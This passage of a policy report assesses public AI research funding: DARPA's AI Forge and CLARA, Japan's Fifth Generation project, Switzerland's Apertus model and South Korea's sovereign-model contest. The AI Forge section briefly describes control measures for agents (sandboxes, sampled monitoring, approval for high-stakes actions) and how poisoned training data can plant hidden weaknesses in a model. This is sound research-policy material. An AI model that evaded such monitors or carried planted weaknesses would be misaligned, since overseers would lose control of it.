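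The fellowship, including its grants, would cost about $40 million a year, or $5–10 million as a pilot. Kraprayoon does not give a cost for the consortium. He suggests that agencies could start on a smaller scale by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research money to security and assurance.

### What the government has done since

The Action Plan appeared the following month and called for a DARPA-led programme with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI. The programme would cover interpretability (understanding why a model does what it does), control (keeping it within the limits people set) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working under attack). The plan overlaps heavily with the memo, but that doesn't show that the memo caused the overlap.

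The result is AI Forge, whose organisers met eight frontier companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies in January 2026 to agree on the problems. DARPA launched the programme on 1 June with 15 research challenges. One interpretability challenge is to develop methods that identify which internal mechanism caused a decision, so that an operator can predict when it will fail. Another, in control, concerns sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an agent can do. Checking every action would make the agent too slow, so DARPA suggests that only high-stakes actions wait for approval, while monitors review the rest afterwards or by sampling. One aim in robustness is to limit the damage from poisoned training data, since a few manipulated files can plant a hidden weakness in a model.

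University teams run projects of up to a year. DARPA originally expected each to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that handles applications, gives a cap of $1.5 million per project for the first round, excluding computing. Teams should publish under permissive open-source licences. Each university may submit one proposal per round, and new rounds are expected roughly every six months. If each round funded eight projects at the cap, which is only a guess, the programme would spend $24 million a year on them.

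After the first call closed, the website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. Awards may have been under negotiation, so the lack of projects and results is weak evidence of how the programme will turn out. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows that the organisers have since moved on to a second set of nine challenges and added a fourth subject, assurance, which includes checking scientific results that human experts can't easily judge.

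AI Forge covers only part of what Kraprayoon wanted. It pays students and postdoctoral researchers through its projects but isn't a standing fellowship, and hardware security is not one of its main subjects. The first set of challenges included research on interactions between agents, which Joe O'Brien of the think tank IAPS had asked for.

DARPA also opened a programme called CLARA in February 2026. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes it as an attempt to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions by explicit logical rules. DARPA hopes to build reusable components that learn from data but whose conclusions people can check by proof. The US government has therefore started to fund this research, but by late 2026 the effort had produced little beyond plans and calls for proposals.

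### Would companies build the components anyway?

Frontier companies have money, skilled staff and customers who complain about errors. They also helped to choose AI Forge's challenges, which suggests that they want the problems solved. DARPA argues that the companies still won't pay for early research with an uncertain return, but may invest once a university has shown that an idea works. That is plausible for some challenges but less convincing for others, such as stopping an agent from exceeding its permissions, since any company selling agents to businesses already has good reason to work on that.

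AI Forge could provide a fair test of the objection, because its projects have published aims and deadlines. If a company released an equivalent tool before a project finished, or soon afterwards without using its work, that would confirm the objection for that project. If companies had nothing similar several years later, or dropped their own version for the public one, the objection would look wrong. An assessor would also have to ask companies about their unpublished internal tools. The British research agency ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand of its Safeguarded AI programme, but this supports the objection only if progress at companies had made the work unnecessary.

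### Will anyone use them?

A safety component only works if people install it, which takes time and training and often reduces speed. Even a mandate may not be enough if the people who must use a safeguard see it as an obstacle. The US government required locks on its nuclear weapons, but Sandberg notes that resentment in the armed forces delayed them for years, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

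DARPA has met a milder form of the problem with formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software lacks certain flaws. Daigle (2025), in *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*, reports that the agency had spent a decade developing such tools and then offered defence companies seed funding to try them. Kathleen Fisher, who ran the DARPA office responsible, called the technology tried and true. Amazon Web Services and the US Air Force were already using formal methods, but DARPA evidently didn't expect most contractors to adopt them without an incentive.

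Funders can follow Sandberg's advice to build protection in from the start, because safeguards added late often achieve little. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government to favour interpretable AI in its own purchasing, especially for high-stakes uses. An advance market commitment would give a new tool at least one customer. AI Forge's process ends with a demonstration to its governing council, and a successful one doesn't oblige anybody to adopt the tool.

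The best evidence would be whether DARPA's seed-funded companies still use formal methods two or three years after the money runs out. If most have stopped, or use them only on contracts that require them, the objection is right. If they have extended the tools to projects that don't require them, usefulness was enough to sustain adoption once companies had got past the initial cost. Download counts would be weak evidence because they include people who tried a tool once.

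### Can a safety tool make AI more capable?

A model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product, so safety research can speed up the technology it is meant to restrain. DARPA says it expects AI Forge's research to help industry and government agencies adopt AI faster. One of AI Forge's first challenges was to secure systems that keep learning after deployment, on the view that their military benefits outweigh their risks. Another was to improve both AI systems that carry out scientific research and methods for checking their results.

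Faster adoption can cancel out an improvement in safety. Suppose an agency gives an AI agent 1,000 tasks a month, and 2% of them, or 20, end in a serious error. A new safeguard halves the error rate to 1%, so the agency trusts the agent with 3,000 tasks a month. Serious errors rise to 30.

Those extra 2,000 tasks also bring benefits, and if people had done them before, they would have made mistakes too, so the results should be compared with how the work would otherwise get done. Tools also differ in how much they speed up development. A test that reveals a dangerous ability does less to speed it up than a training method that improves every answer, and repairing a flaw in hospital software adds nothing to a model's abilities. Funders who worry about this objection can favour tests and defensive software.

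An assessor could test this objection on AI Forge by following an agency that adopts one of the tools and recording the error rate, the total number of serious errors, and any new powers the agency gives its agents. A rise in the total without a matching fall in human errors would confirm the objection, as would a developer using the tool mainly to train a stronger model. If errors fell while the agents' duties stayed much the same, the tool would have done what its funders intended.

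### Does public money replace private money?

Funding a tool that developers use widely may still be a poor use of public money if a company would otherwise have paid for it. The terms offered to companies make this a reasonable worry. Kraprayoon proposes giving them government-funded researchers to work on the companies' deployment problems, and DARPA advertises AI Forge to them as a way to use the country's best university talent. If the government spends 10 units on a problem and a company drops its plan to spend 4, total spending rises by only 6. Grants can also draw scarce researchers away from other safety work.

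The reply is that public money can attract private money. Companies in Kraprayoon's consortium would contribute models, computing and engineers, and DARPA wants AI Forge to encourage companies to invest more later. In-kind contributions are hard to value, though. Computing credits may cost a company far less than their list price and may go to research it would have supported anyway.

One way to test whether AI Forge's grants add to private funding or replace it is to compare the university teams its council narrowly accepts with those it narrowly rejects, since the two groups should be similar. If the rejected teams soon find company money and do the same research, the grants have mostly replaced private funding. If the rejected projects are mostly abandoned while the funded ones attract further investment, the grants have supported research that would not otherwise have happened. An assessor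 would also want to know what the participating companies spent on safety research before and after they joined. The companies would probably disclose this only if the government made it a condition of taking part.

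## Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project, 1982 to 1992

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project is the clearest completed example of a government trying to overtake the leaders in computing with a new technical approach. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) planned it between 1979 and 1981, after Japanese companies had followed American and British designs for decades. The ministry wanted original research, partly to answer criticism that Japan exploited foreign knowledge without adding to it.

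The name refers to generations of hardware, from vacuum tubes through transistors to chips with ever more components. The first four generations used the design associated with the mathematician John von Neumann, in which a processor carries out one instruction after another. MITI's planners thought conventional computers were too limited for "knowledge information processing", which roughly meant programs that reason from stored facts. They proposed a machine whose basic operation would be logical inference, with about a thousand processors working at once.

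### Programming in logic

A conventional program tells the computer what to do and in what order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the machine works out how to answer a question from them. Hewitt (2009), in *Middle History of Logic Programming*, defines it broadly as using logic to infer computational steps from existing propositions. Here is a complete program in Prolog, the language with which the project began:

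```
parent(aiko, ben).
parent(ben, chie).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines mean that Aiko is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Chie. The third means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Aiko's grandchildren, Prolog sets X to Aiko and looks for one of her children. It finds Ben, substitutes him for Y in the second condition, and finds Chie. Each step is a logical inference, so engineers rated these machines in LIPS, or logical inferences per second. Prolog can also use the same three lines to find Chie's grandparents.

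However, Prolog is poorly suited to parallel machines. Suppose Aiko has another child, Dai, who has no children. Prolog may try Dai first, fail, then go back and try Ben. With hundreds of processors, some may already have acted on the abandoned guess. In *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, Kahaner (1993) relays an overview in which Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leaders, calls Prolog's lack of concurrency a serious problem.

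Kazunori Ueda, a researcher on the project, designed a language called Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC) so that processors would never have to undo work. Each GHC rule starts with a test, called the guard. Once a rule passes its test, the program commits to that rule and drops the alternatives. The project built its main programming language, KL1, on GHC.

The drawback was that a program that committed to Dai would fail without trying Ben, unless the programmer had written the search by hand. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992), Warren doubted that this was still logic programming in the original sense. KL1 programmers also had to specify which work could run in parallel, although one attraction of logic programming was that a system might determine this automatically.

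Hewitt makes a more fundamental objection. Robert Kowalski, a pioneer of logic programming, placed the most value on the discovery that deduction could subsume computation. Hewitt cites mathematical models of concurrency to argue that in general it can't. If he is right, logic was a poor foundation for the parallel-computing half of the project in particular.

### Money, people and targets

In 1982 MITI and Japanese computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to carry out the project. The plan allowed three years for basic technologies, four for subsystems and three for a complete prototype, and MITI later added an eleventh year. Kahaner's summary gives budgets of about 8 billion yen for the initial stage, 22 billion for the middle one, 21 billion for 1989 to 1991 and 3.6 billion for 1992, all from MITI. *A Retrospective and Prospects of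 the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million. Other dollar figures start at just over $300 million, largely because the exchange rate moved so much. Even $417 million, unadjusted for inflation, is less than the estimated $480 million cost of Grok 4's training run in 2025.

ICOT had about 100 researchers at a time, nearly all under 35, and most were company employees on three-year assignments. According to Tokyo Weekender, graduates joined a partner company first and moved to ICOT about six months later, which suited a system of lifetime employment. Warren saw this staffing arrangement as a handicap, because ICOT could not choose most of its staff and had little continuity below the research leaders.

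The project aimed to build a prototype with 1,000 processors that would make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second. Warren puts the best Prolog performance at the time of the announcement at 40,000 inferences a second, so even the low end of that range required a 2,500-fold increase.

The project's larger aim was vaguer. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro visited ICOT in 1982 and wrote at the time that its ultimate goal was integrated hardware and software for the major computer applications of the next decade, a statement he quoted to the project ten years later (Shapiro 1992, in *Report*). A history from San José State University describes AI operating systems that would find out what the user wanted and do it.

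Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran ICOT's research, complained in 1992 that critics were judging the project by dreams aired at a 1981 conference. He said the planners had shortened the list and dropped machine translation by the launch. In 1989 he told the Los Angeles Times that the main goal was now parallel processing and related programming, not language comprehension. It would be unfair to fault ICOT for not building a machine that thinks like a person. Shapiro's wording is a fairer standard because it came from a sympathetic researcher who knew the plan.

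### What ICOT delivered

ICOT's first machine was the PSI, a single-processor workstation that ran an extended version of Prolog. About 500 came into use. By 1989 the project had a parallel machine with 64 processors, but it showed only a 16-processor version in the United States because the larger one was too heavy to bring.

Five designs of Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) followed. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* lists maximum sizes from 16 to 512 processors, so the largest design had about half the target number. In that design, each group of eight processors shared a memory, and up to 64 groups exchanged messages over a network. Another design connected 256 processors in a grid.

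ICOT's description of the machines, *What is PIM?*, gives a speed of 300,000 to 600,000 "reductions" (KL1's equivalent of inferences) a second for each processor in the two main models. It gives about 250 million for the full 512-processor machine. That is roughly 512 times 500,000, so the figure looks like a calculation rather than a measurement of the whole machine. The figure is also for "append", a tiny routine that joins two lists and needs little communication between processors.

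Warren accepted that ICOT had passed 100 million inferences a second and called this remarkable, but noted that a KL1 inference does somewhat less work than a Prolog one. ICOT reached the lower end of its speed target, at least at peak, but by June 1992 it had not shown that a real application could sustain such speeds. Most of the gain came from the number of processors. Each processor performed about 490,000 reductions a second, only about 12 times as fast as the best Prolog system of a decade earlier.

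ICOT also wrote a complete operating system, PIMOS, in KL1, and demonstrated about twenty programs for tasks such as circuit layout, protein comparison, theorem proving and legal reasoning. Tokyo Weekender credits the project with 382 patents and 2,371 technical reports and memoranda.

### Why it did not overtake anyone

In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) judged the project's economic impact so far to be "probably close to zero", but he thought this was the wrong test for basic research. Computer companies did not adopt the machines, in large part because of the ordinary processors that ICOT had hoped to surpass.

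Warren found that by 1992, advanced general-purpose processors matched or beat the PSI at running logic programs. He thought commercial parallel machines might also come close to the PIM if somebody moved ICOT's software to them. Chip capacity was quadrupling about every three years, according to Furukawa's overview. If ordinary computers sped up at the same rate, a special machine that was four times as fast as an ordinary one when design began would lose that advantage if it took three years to build. Bibel's *Evaluation Report* describes the same problem but predicts that dedicated logic machines would eventually become crucial, though more than thirty years later that has not happened.

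The hardware also limited the use of the software. In 1992 MITI released more than 70 programs free of charge, with source code and no restrictions on use, but the large ones ran only on a PSI or a PIM, which hardly anyone outside Japan had. ICOT offered a version of KL1 for Unix, the standard operating system on research workstations, but Kahaner's summary describes it as suitable for learning the language and unable to run the large programs. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, added that it was hard to take only parts of the system. Shapiro reports that when foreign researchers met to evaluate the project, all seemed to agree that proprietary machines had reduced the software's impact, and that some called the scale of the hardware spending a mistake.

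After the main project ended, MITI paid for two more years of work, mainly to move the software to ordinary computers. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, December 1994) compared the PIM with KLIC, a new version of KL1 for Unix workstations. By the time of this work, potential users had already had years to settle on other tools.

The remaining problem was demand. Fuchi told Creative Computing (1984) that a national project should not look for short-term benefits, and that the real impact would be on personal computers. Personal computers spread, but they used ordinary chips, and their buyers wanted graphical interfaces and, later, the internet. Japanese companies had tried expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules, but according to Kahaner's summary, a MITI-linked computing centre noted that a lack of established development techniques was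 holding these systems back. In 1992, industry officials usually told visitors that the project had had very little effect on their companies.

ICOT had also measured its success mainly by how fast its machines ran its own kind of program. Warren recommended the harder test of whether an application performed better than it would under other approaches, for about the same programming effort. Without that comparison, a company had no strong reason to switch to ICOT's approach.

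Warren partly blamed a rigid plan that set phases, milestones and machines years in advance. ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* disputes this, since ICOT settled the details of each stage only at the end of the previous one. Both accounts are partly right. The project changed its main language after a few years, but it kept building special hardware to the end.

### The case in its defence

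Most of the favourable appraisals come from people with a stake in the field. Shapiro described the evaluation workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against two MITI officials, with logic-programming researchers standing up one after another to ask that ICOT be extended. The researchers' criticism of the hardware is better evidence than their praise, because it did not help their cause.

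The best-supported benefit is the training of researchers. Nearly 200 people worked at ICOT and then returned to their companies with experience of parallel computing, so the staffing system probably helped to spread these skills, although it hurt the research. Warren rated ICOT's work as equal to that of three comparable institutes in the United States and Europe. Overbeek's *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92* credits Japan's commitment with starting sizeable research projects on logic programming in several countries. The project probably also did work that would not have happened otherwise, since no company was likely to pay for an operating system written entirely in a new logic language, but few people outside the project used that system.

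Another defence is that the verdict came too early. *FGCS Assessment* (1992) argues that ten years is not a long time in basic research, and Bibel thought the eventual impact might be enormous. That was reasonable in 1992, and ICOT has since proved right about parallel hardware, because modern AI runs on chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. But those chips grew out of the market for computer graphics, and ICOT seems to have had little part in their development. The models running on them also learn from data, whereas ICOT bet on reasoning from rules that people have written.

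### Programmes founded in response

Other governments reacted to the announcement well before the project had produced results. Britain ran the Alvey Programme from 1984 to 1990, and the European Community started ESPRIT, a joint research programme in information technology. The US Defense Department spent about $1 billion, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project, on the Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993. The initiative covered chips, computer architecture and AI software.

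Warren distinguishes programmes that responded to a perceived threat, such as Alvey, from institutes in Sweden and Germany that took up ICOT's scientific ideas. Either way, the episode supports Belfield's worry that rivals will answer a national project with their own. The project's largest effect on computing research may therefore have been the money other governments spent because of it.

### What may not carry over to AI today

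ICOT had to build its own computers to test its idea. Today a team developing a new kind of AI model, like the teams in Germany's Next Frontier AI Challenge, can rent the same chips as the leading companies and publish weights that run on standard equipment. Such a team would face ICOT's hardware problem only if its method needed unusual hardware or ran badly on chips that manufacturers have tuned for existing models.

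Demand is also much clearer now than in 1982, when MITI's planners had to guess what people would do with knowledge processing. Millions of people and companies already pay for general-purpose AI. A public laboratory that made a distinctly better model would probably find users quickly, though it would have to beat free models as well as paid ones.

Public projects today also have to catch competitors who keep improving, and the problem is now harder. During ICOT's decade of work, its competitors' main advantage was steady improvement in chips. Today's leaders gain from better chips, better methods and far larger budgets, so a public project has less time before its starting assumptions go out of date. The failure of logic programming is weaker evidence about today's projects, because it shows only that one alternative to the mainstream lost under the conditions of the 1980s. A different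 alternative could still do better.

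## Large models already trained with public money in Switzerland and South Korea

Unlike ICOT, public programmes in Switzerland and South Korea have trained conventional language models on standard Nvidia chips, so outsiders can test the results against commercial models. The Swiss team wanted to show that a developer can build a large model openly while respecting the wishes of people whose text it uses. The South Korean government wanted models nearly as good as the best in the world.

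### How the Swiss team built Apertus

EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, released the language model Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. An important predecessor was BLOOM, a multilingual model that the BigScience research collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer and released in 2022. BLOOM covered less than a tenth as many languages as Apertus. BigScience also disclosed far more about its training than most developers do.

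The larger Apertus model has the same size and token count as the model in the earlier worked example, so its pre-training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest it has published, is about 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly 80 times as much. Apertus used less than a third of the compute Belfield gives for GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier.

The team used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in CSCS's Alps supercomputer. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 4.4 million chip-hours in the worked example would cost about $9 million, excluding salaries, experiments and the smaller model.

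The team also changed the network and the training procedure to save compute. In a test on a model with 3 billion parameters, the new design matched a conventional one after training on 30–40% fewer tokens. But the schedule for the full run was too tight to work out the best learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and the team suspects it set the rate too low for the 70-billion-parameter model. It also tried a less precise number format that ran about 26% faster, but the model's error jumped after some 300 billion tokens and the team had to switch back. A company with many more chips could have tested both choices at a larger scale first.

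### Opt-outs and memorised text

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs not to collect their pages. Developers who respect these files usually check them only on the day they collect the text. The Swiss team instead checked the files as they stood in January 2025, for the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If an owner had refused AI companies by then, the team deleted that site's text from its entire archive, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of its English data and 4% of its non-English data.

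The rule has gaps. When the team could not find a site's robots.txt file, it kept the site's text. The filter also works by website, so it would not protect an author whose article somebody had copied to another site.

To stop Apertus from reciting its training text, the team used a method called Goldfish loss. In ordinary pre-training, the model's error on every token counts. Goldfish loss leaves out about one token in 50:

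loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

P is the probability that the model gives to the correct token xᵢ. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if the training code skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. A fixed function of the previous 50 tokens determines whether the code skips a token. If the same passage appears 100 times, the code skips the same tokens each time, so the model never learns them from that passage. When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and its output tends to differ from the original.

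Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this by planting passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, each between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the finished model the start of a passage and compared its continuation with the real one. The overlap was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 however often the passage had appeared, and about the same for passages the model had never seen.

The method failed on 22 of the 10,672 planted passages, where the overlap was at least 0.7. All 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these works with slightly different spacing or line breaks. Even one changed token makes the code skip different words, so the model can learn from one copy what it missed in another. The protection is therefore probably weakest for widely copied text, including popular copyrighted works such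 as song lyrics.

### How good Apertus is

Before post-training, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5% on tests of general language understanding, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. It was behind on factual knowledge, with 58.9% against 66.7%. The gap was much wider after post-training. The table gives percentages for the post-trained models. OLMo 2 comes from Allen AI, an American non-profit that also publishes its training data, and Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

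| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming, ten attempts (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (HarmBench; lower is better) | 31.9 | 22.5 | 38.8 | 10.6 |

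Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama models on a similar amount of text, so pre-training compute explains little of the difference. Data quality and post-training probably explain more. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most of the competing models, unlike Apertus, had received additional reinforcement learning, which is known to improve mathematics and coding. A public team with enough computing power for one large run therefore matched a rich company at the basic task of modelling language, but not at turning the result into a capable assistant. Llama 3.3 was already nine months old and well short of the frontier.

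Apertus did best where companies have little reason to compete. It beat Llama 3.3 at translating between German and all six written varieties of Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four official languages. Its base model scored highest in the comparison on XCOPA, a multilingual test of common-sense reasoning. But Llama and Qwen answered more questions about Switzerland correctly.

Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, who co-leads Apertus, says in a CSCS announcement (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models", so it would be unfair to call it a failed attempt to reach the frontier.

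In EPFL's *Apertus*, Martin Jaggi, who leads the project with Schlag and Antoine Bosselut, said the goal was to provide a blueprint for a trustworthy, sovereign and inclusive model. He said this at the release, so it is a weaker standard for judging the project than a target set in advance. But outsiders can check much of what he described, because the team published the weights, the code, intermediate versions of the model and scripts to rebuild the training data.

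### Who uses Apertus

CSCS lists several users of Apertus. The canton of Ticino runs an internal translation service on the model to avoid sending sensitive documents to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to prepare local political news and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Researchers at EPFL, which helped develop Apertus, made it one of the base models for MeditronFO, an open framework for building medical language models.

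In July 2026 the team released version 1.5, which accepts images and sound. The team says it is also better at reasoning, following instructions and using tools. The team also released 16 compact models for cheaper hardware. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), anyone can try version 1.5 through Public AI's chat service. Hack Apertus, a series of hackathons running until May 2027, may produce more applications, but it is too early to count them.

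Ticino and Bajour could also have run Llama or Qwen on their own computers, but Apertus gave them a model whose origins they can inspect, which Bajour's editor says his newsroom values. This advantage is larger for researchers who want to trace how a model learned something, since they need its training data and intermediate versions. OLMo 2 already offered both, with a focus on English. Apertus added many more languages and stricter rules on data.

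### South Korea's competition

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a competition in June 2025 to develop a home-grown model with at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, and planned to eliminate some at each stage until two remained.

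The teams received access to computing power and datasets. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) puts the government's supply at about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and 1,000 in the second. If one team had all 1,000 for six months, and each was twice as fast as the H100 in the worked example, the team could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is twice what Apertus needed but about a fortieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The companies could also add their own chips.

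The 95% target had two weaknesses. It did not fix a date for the frontier, which at 14 ECI points a year would have risen by about 21 points in the 18 months after the launch. Whether a model meets the target also depends heavily on the choice of test. *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* (서, 2026) describes a Seoul National University study that asked Korean and foreign models 9,396 questions. In basic science, the best Korean model scored 95.4% and the best foreign one 99.1%. The Korean model reached 96% of the leader's score, enough to meet the target, but made five times as many mistakes. In common-sense reasoning, the best Korean model reached only 75% of the leader's score.

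Foreign models led in all seven areas of that study, even though it tested ability in Korean. The Korean models it tested were older than the competition entries, so the study does not establish how good the entries are. But it casts doubt on the idea that a domestic developer automatically has an advantage in its own language.

### The first cut, and what "from scratch" means

The ministry announced the first results in January 2026. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that teams could earn 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user feedback. LG came first in all three categories. The ministry had intended to drop one team but dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI.

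Naver had been one of the favourites. The ministry objected that it had fine-tuned existing foreign models, when the rules required teams to train their own from scratch. The rule exists because a team that only adapts a foreign model has not shown that it could replace one. But it is hard to say how much borrowing the rule should allow, because nearly all language models share the same basic published design and developers routinely reuse other people's software and data.

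Apertus would probably count as trained from scratch, because the Swiss team trained all its parameters itself, but it still relied on other developers' work. The team adapted its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, from one by the French company Mistral. In post-training, it used a scoring model derived from Llama to rate ordinary answers and one from Alibaba to rate answers on controversial subjects. This reliance matters little if the concern is that a foreign supplier could withdraw something, because the Swiss team already has the files. But even Apertus might fall short if the aim is to prove that a country can build every part itself.

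The ministry then opened an extra round to fill the empty place. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), Naver, NC AI and Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, declined to apply. The place went to the start-up Motif Technologies.

### The second cut

In August the ministry judged four new models using the same split of 40, 35 and 25 points. For the user score, it recruited 200 members of the public to try the models over four days (안, 2026, *독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나*). The panel matched the population by age and sex, from teenagers to people in their sixties. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and the ministry eliminated Motif.

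Motif scored by far the highest on the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of independent tests by the company Artificial Analysis and has a maximum of 100. The table gives the models' scores from August and from 2 December 2026. Artificial Analysis switched to a new version of the index between those dates, and the two columns are not comparable because the versions use different tests.

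| Team | August score | Result | December score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | Eliminated | Not listed |
| Upstage | 37 | Advanced | 14 |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced | 9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced | 8 |

Lee (2026) gives the August scores in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* and reports that Motif filed an objection and asked for detailed marks. The ministry replied that Motif had done less well on usability and practical application. In October the same three teams were still in the competition.

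The scoring system made this result possible. On the ministry's own benchmarks, only 4 of the 40 points separated the best team from the worst, although Motif's score from Artificial Analysis was one and a half times LG's. The user scores differed by 5 points and the expert scores by 2.4, so a team could easily make up for weak benchmark scores. LG apparently did so, as 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, reports that it came last on benchmarks but first with both experts and the public. This conflicts with The Korea Times, which reports that a different team led each category.

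Counting usability is reasonable. In 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warns that giving a global index too much weight would direct the national budget towards foreign leaderboards. He would use such an index as a pass mark or for 20–30% of the score. But he also wants evaluators to measure usability with reproducible figures, such as response time and running cost, rather than impressions. Another expert points out that a panel may be rating the interface more than the model. These criticisms are persuasive. If the goal is 95% of the frontier, the ministry needed a better-documented reason for eliminating the team closest to it.

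### Official claims and independent scores

On 1 December 2026, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that a related project, three free public chatbots from SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign AI services. The chatbots were due to launch on 15 December (ABC Color, *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre*, 2026).

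The December scores in the table show a much larger gap. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, which relays reporting by the Korean outlet The Elec, reports a score of 66 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Upstage's 14 is about a fifth of that, and LG's 8 is about an eighth. A model at 95% of the leader's score would have about 63.

The two claims are about slightly different things. The minister was describing a finished service, which can add search, government data and a limited amount of help from foreign models. Such a service could satisfy someone who wants help with a tax form even if its model fails hard scientific problems. An index score is also not a percentage of ability, so a model with 14 points is not one-fifth as useful as one with 66. But the government has not said which foreign services it used for comparison, or on what tests, so its 90% figure is much weaker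 evidence than an independent score.

LG's newer results raise the same problem. In November it opened K-EXAONE 2.5 to outside developers for free and claimed that the model had improved by more than 70% across 24 benchmarks in eight weeks. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports that it scored 74.6 on a test of office automation, almost level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 74.9. The previous version had scored 16.9. LG ran these tests itself, and V4.1 Flash is a lightweight model, not DeepSeek's best. LG also cut the number of supported languages from ten to two. Some of the gain is probably real, but a jump that large on one benchmark could also come from training for that kind of test. LG says it will reach frontier-level performance by January 2027, which independent testers will be able to check.

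The government has moved away from its original target. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that officials acknowledge how much the field has changed and now want the models to come closer to widely used open-weight ones. The third evaluation is under way, and the ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027. The programme has not yet formally failed, but nothing published by early December suggests that it will reach 95% of the frontier.

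A separate frontier programme is due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data, and companies must match the public investment (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Leicht thought a serious attempt at the frontier would need about 3 million chips of the previous generation. Even if each new chip did the work of five old ones, the publicly funded chips would provide less than 2% of that computing power. The programme's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which is more modest than its name suggests.

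### Use and additionality in South Korea

Korean developers are free to choose which models they build on, and they mostly choose foreign ones. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, cites a count of 1,845 models that Korean developers published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, between January and August 2026. About 49% were built on Chinese models, 36% on American ones and 15% on Korean ones. The count partly reflects choices made before the second-round models existed.

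Kim (2026), in *KT Processes 500 Billion AI Tokens on OpenRouter*, reports that the telecom company KT handled 500 billion tokens in a month on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. But four of the seven models KT offered were foreign, including one from Google, and KT gave no separate total for the Korean ones, so the figure is better evidence of demand for KT's computers than for Korean models.

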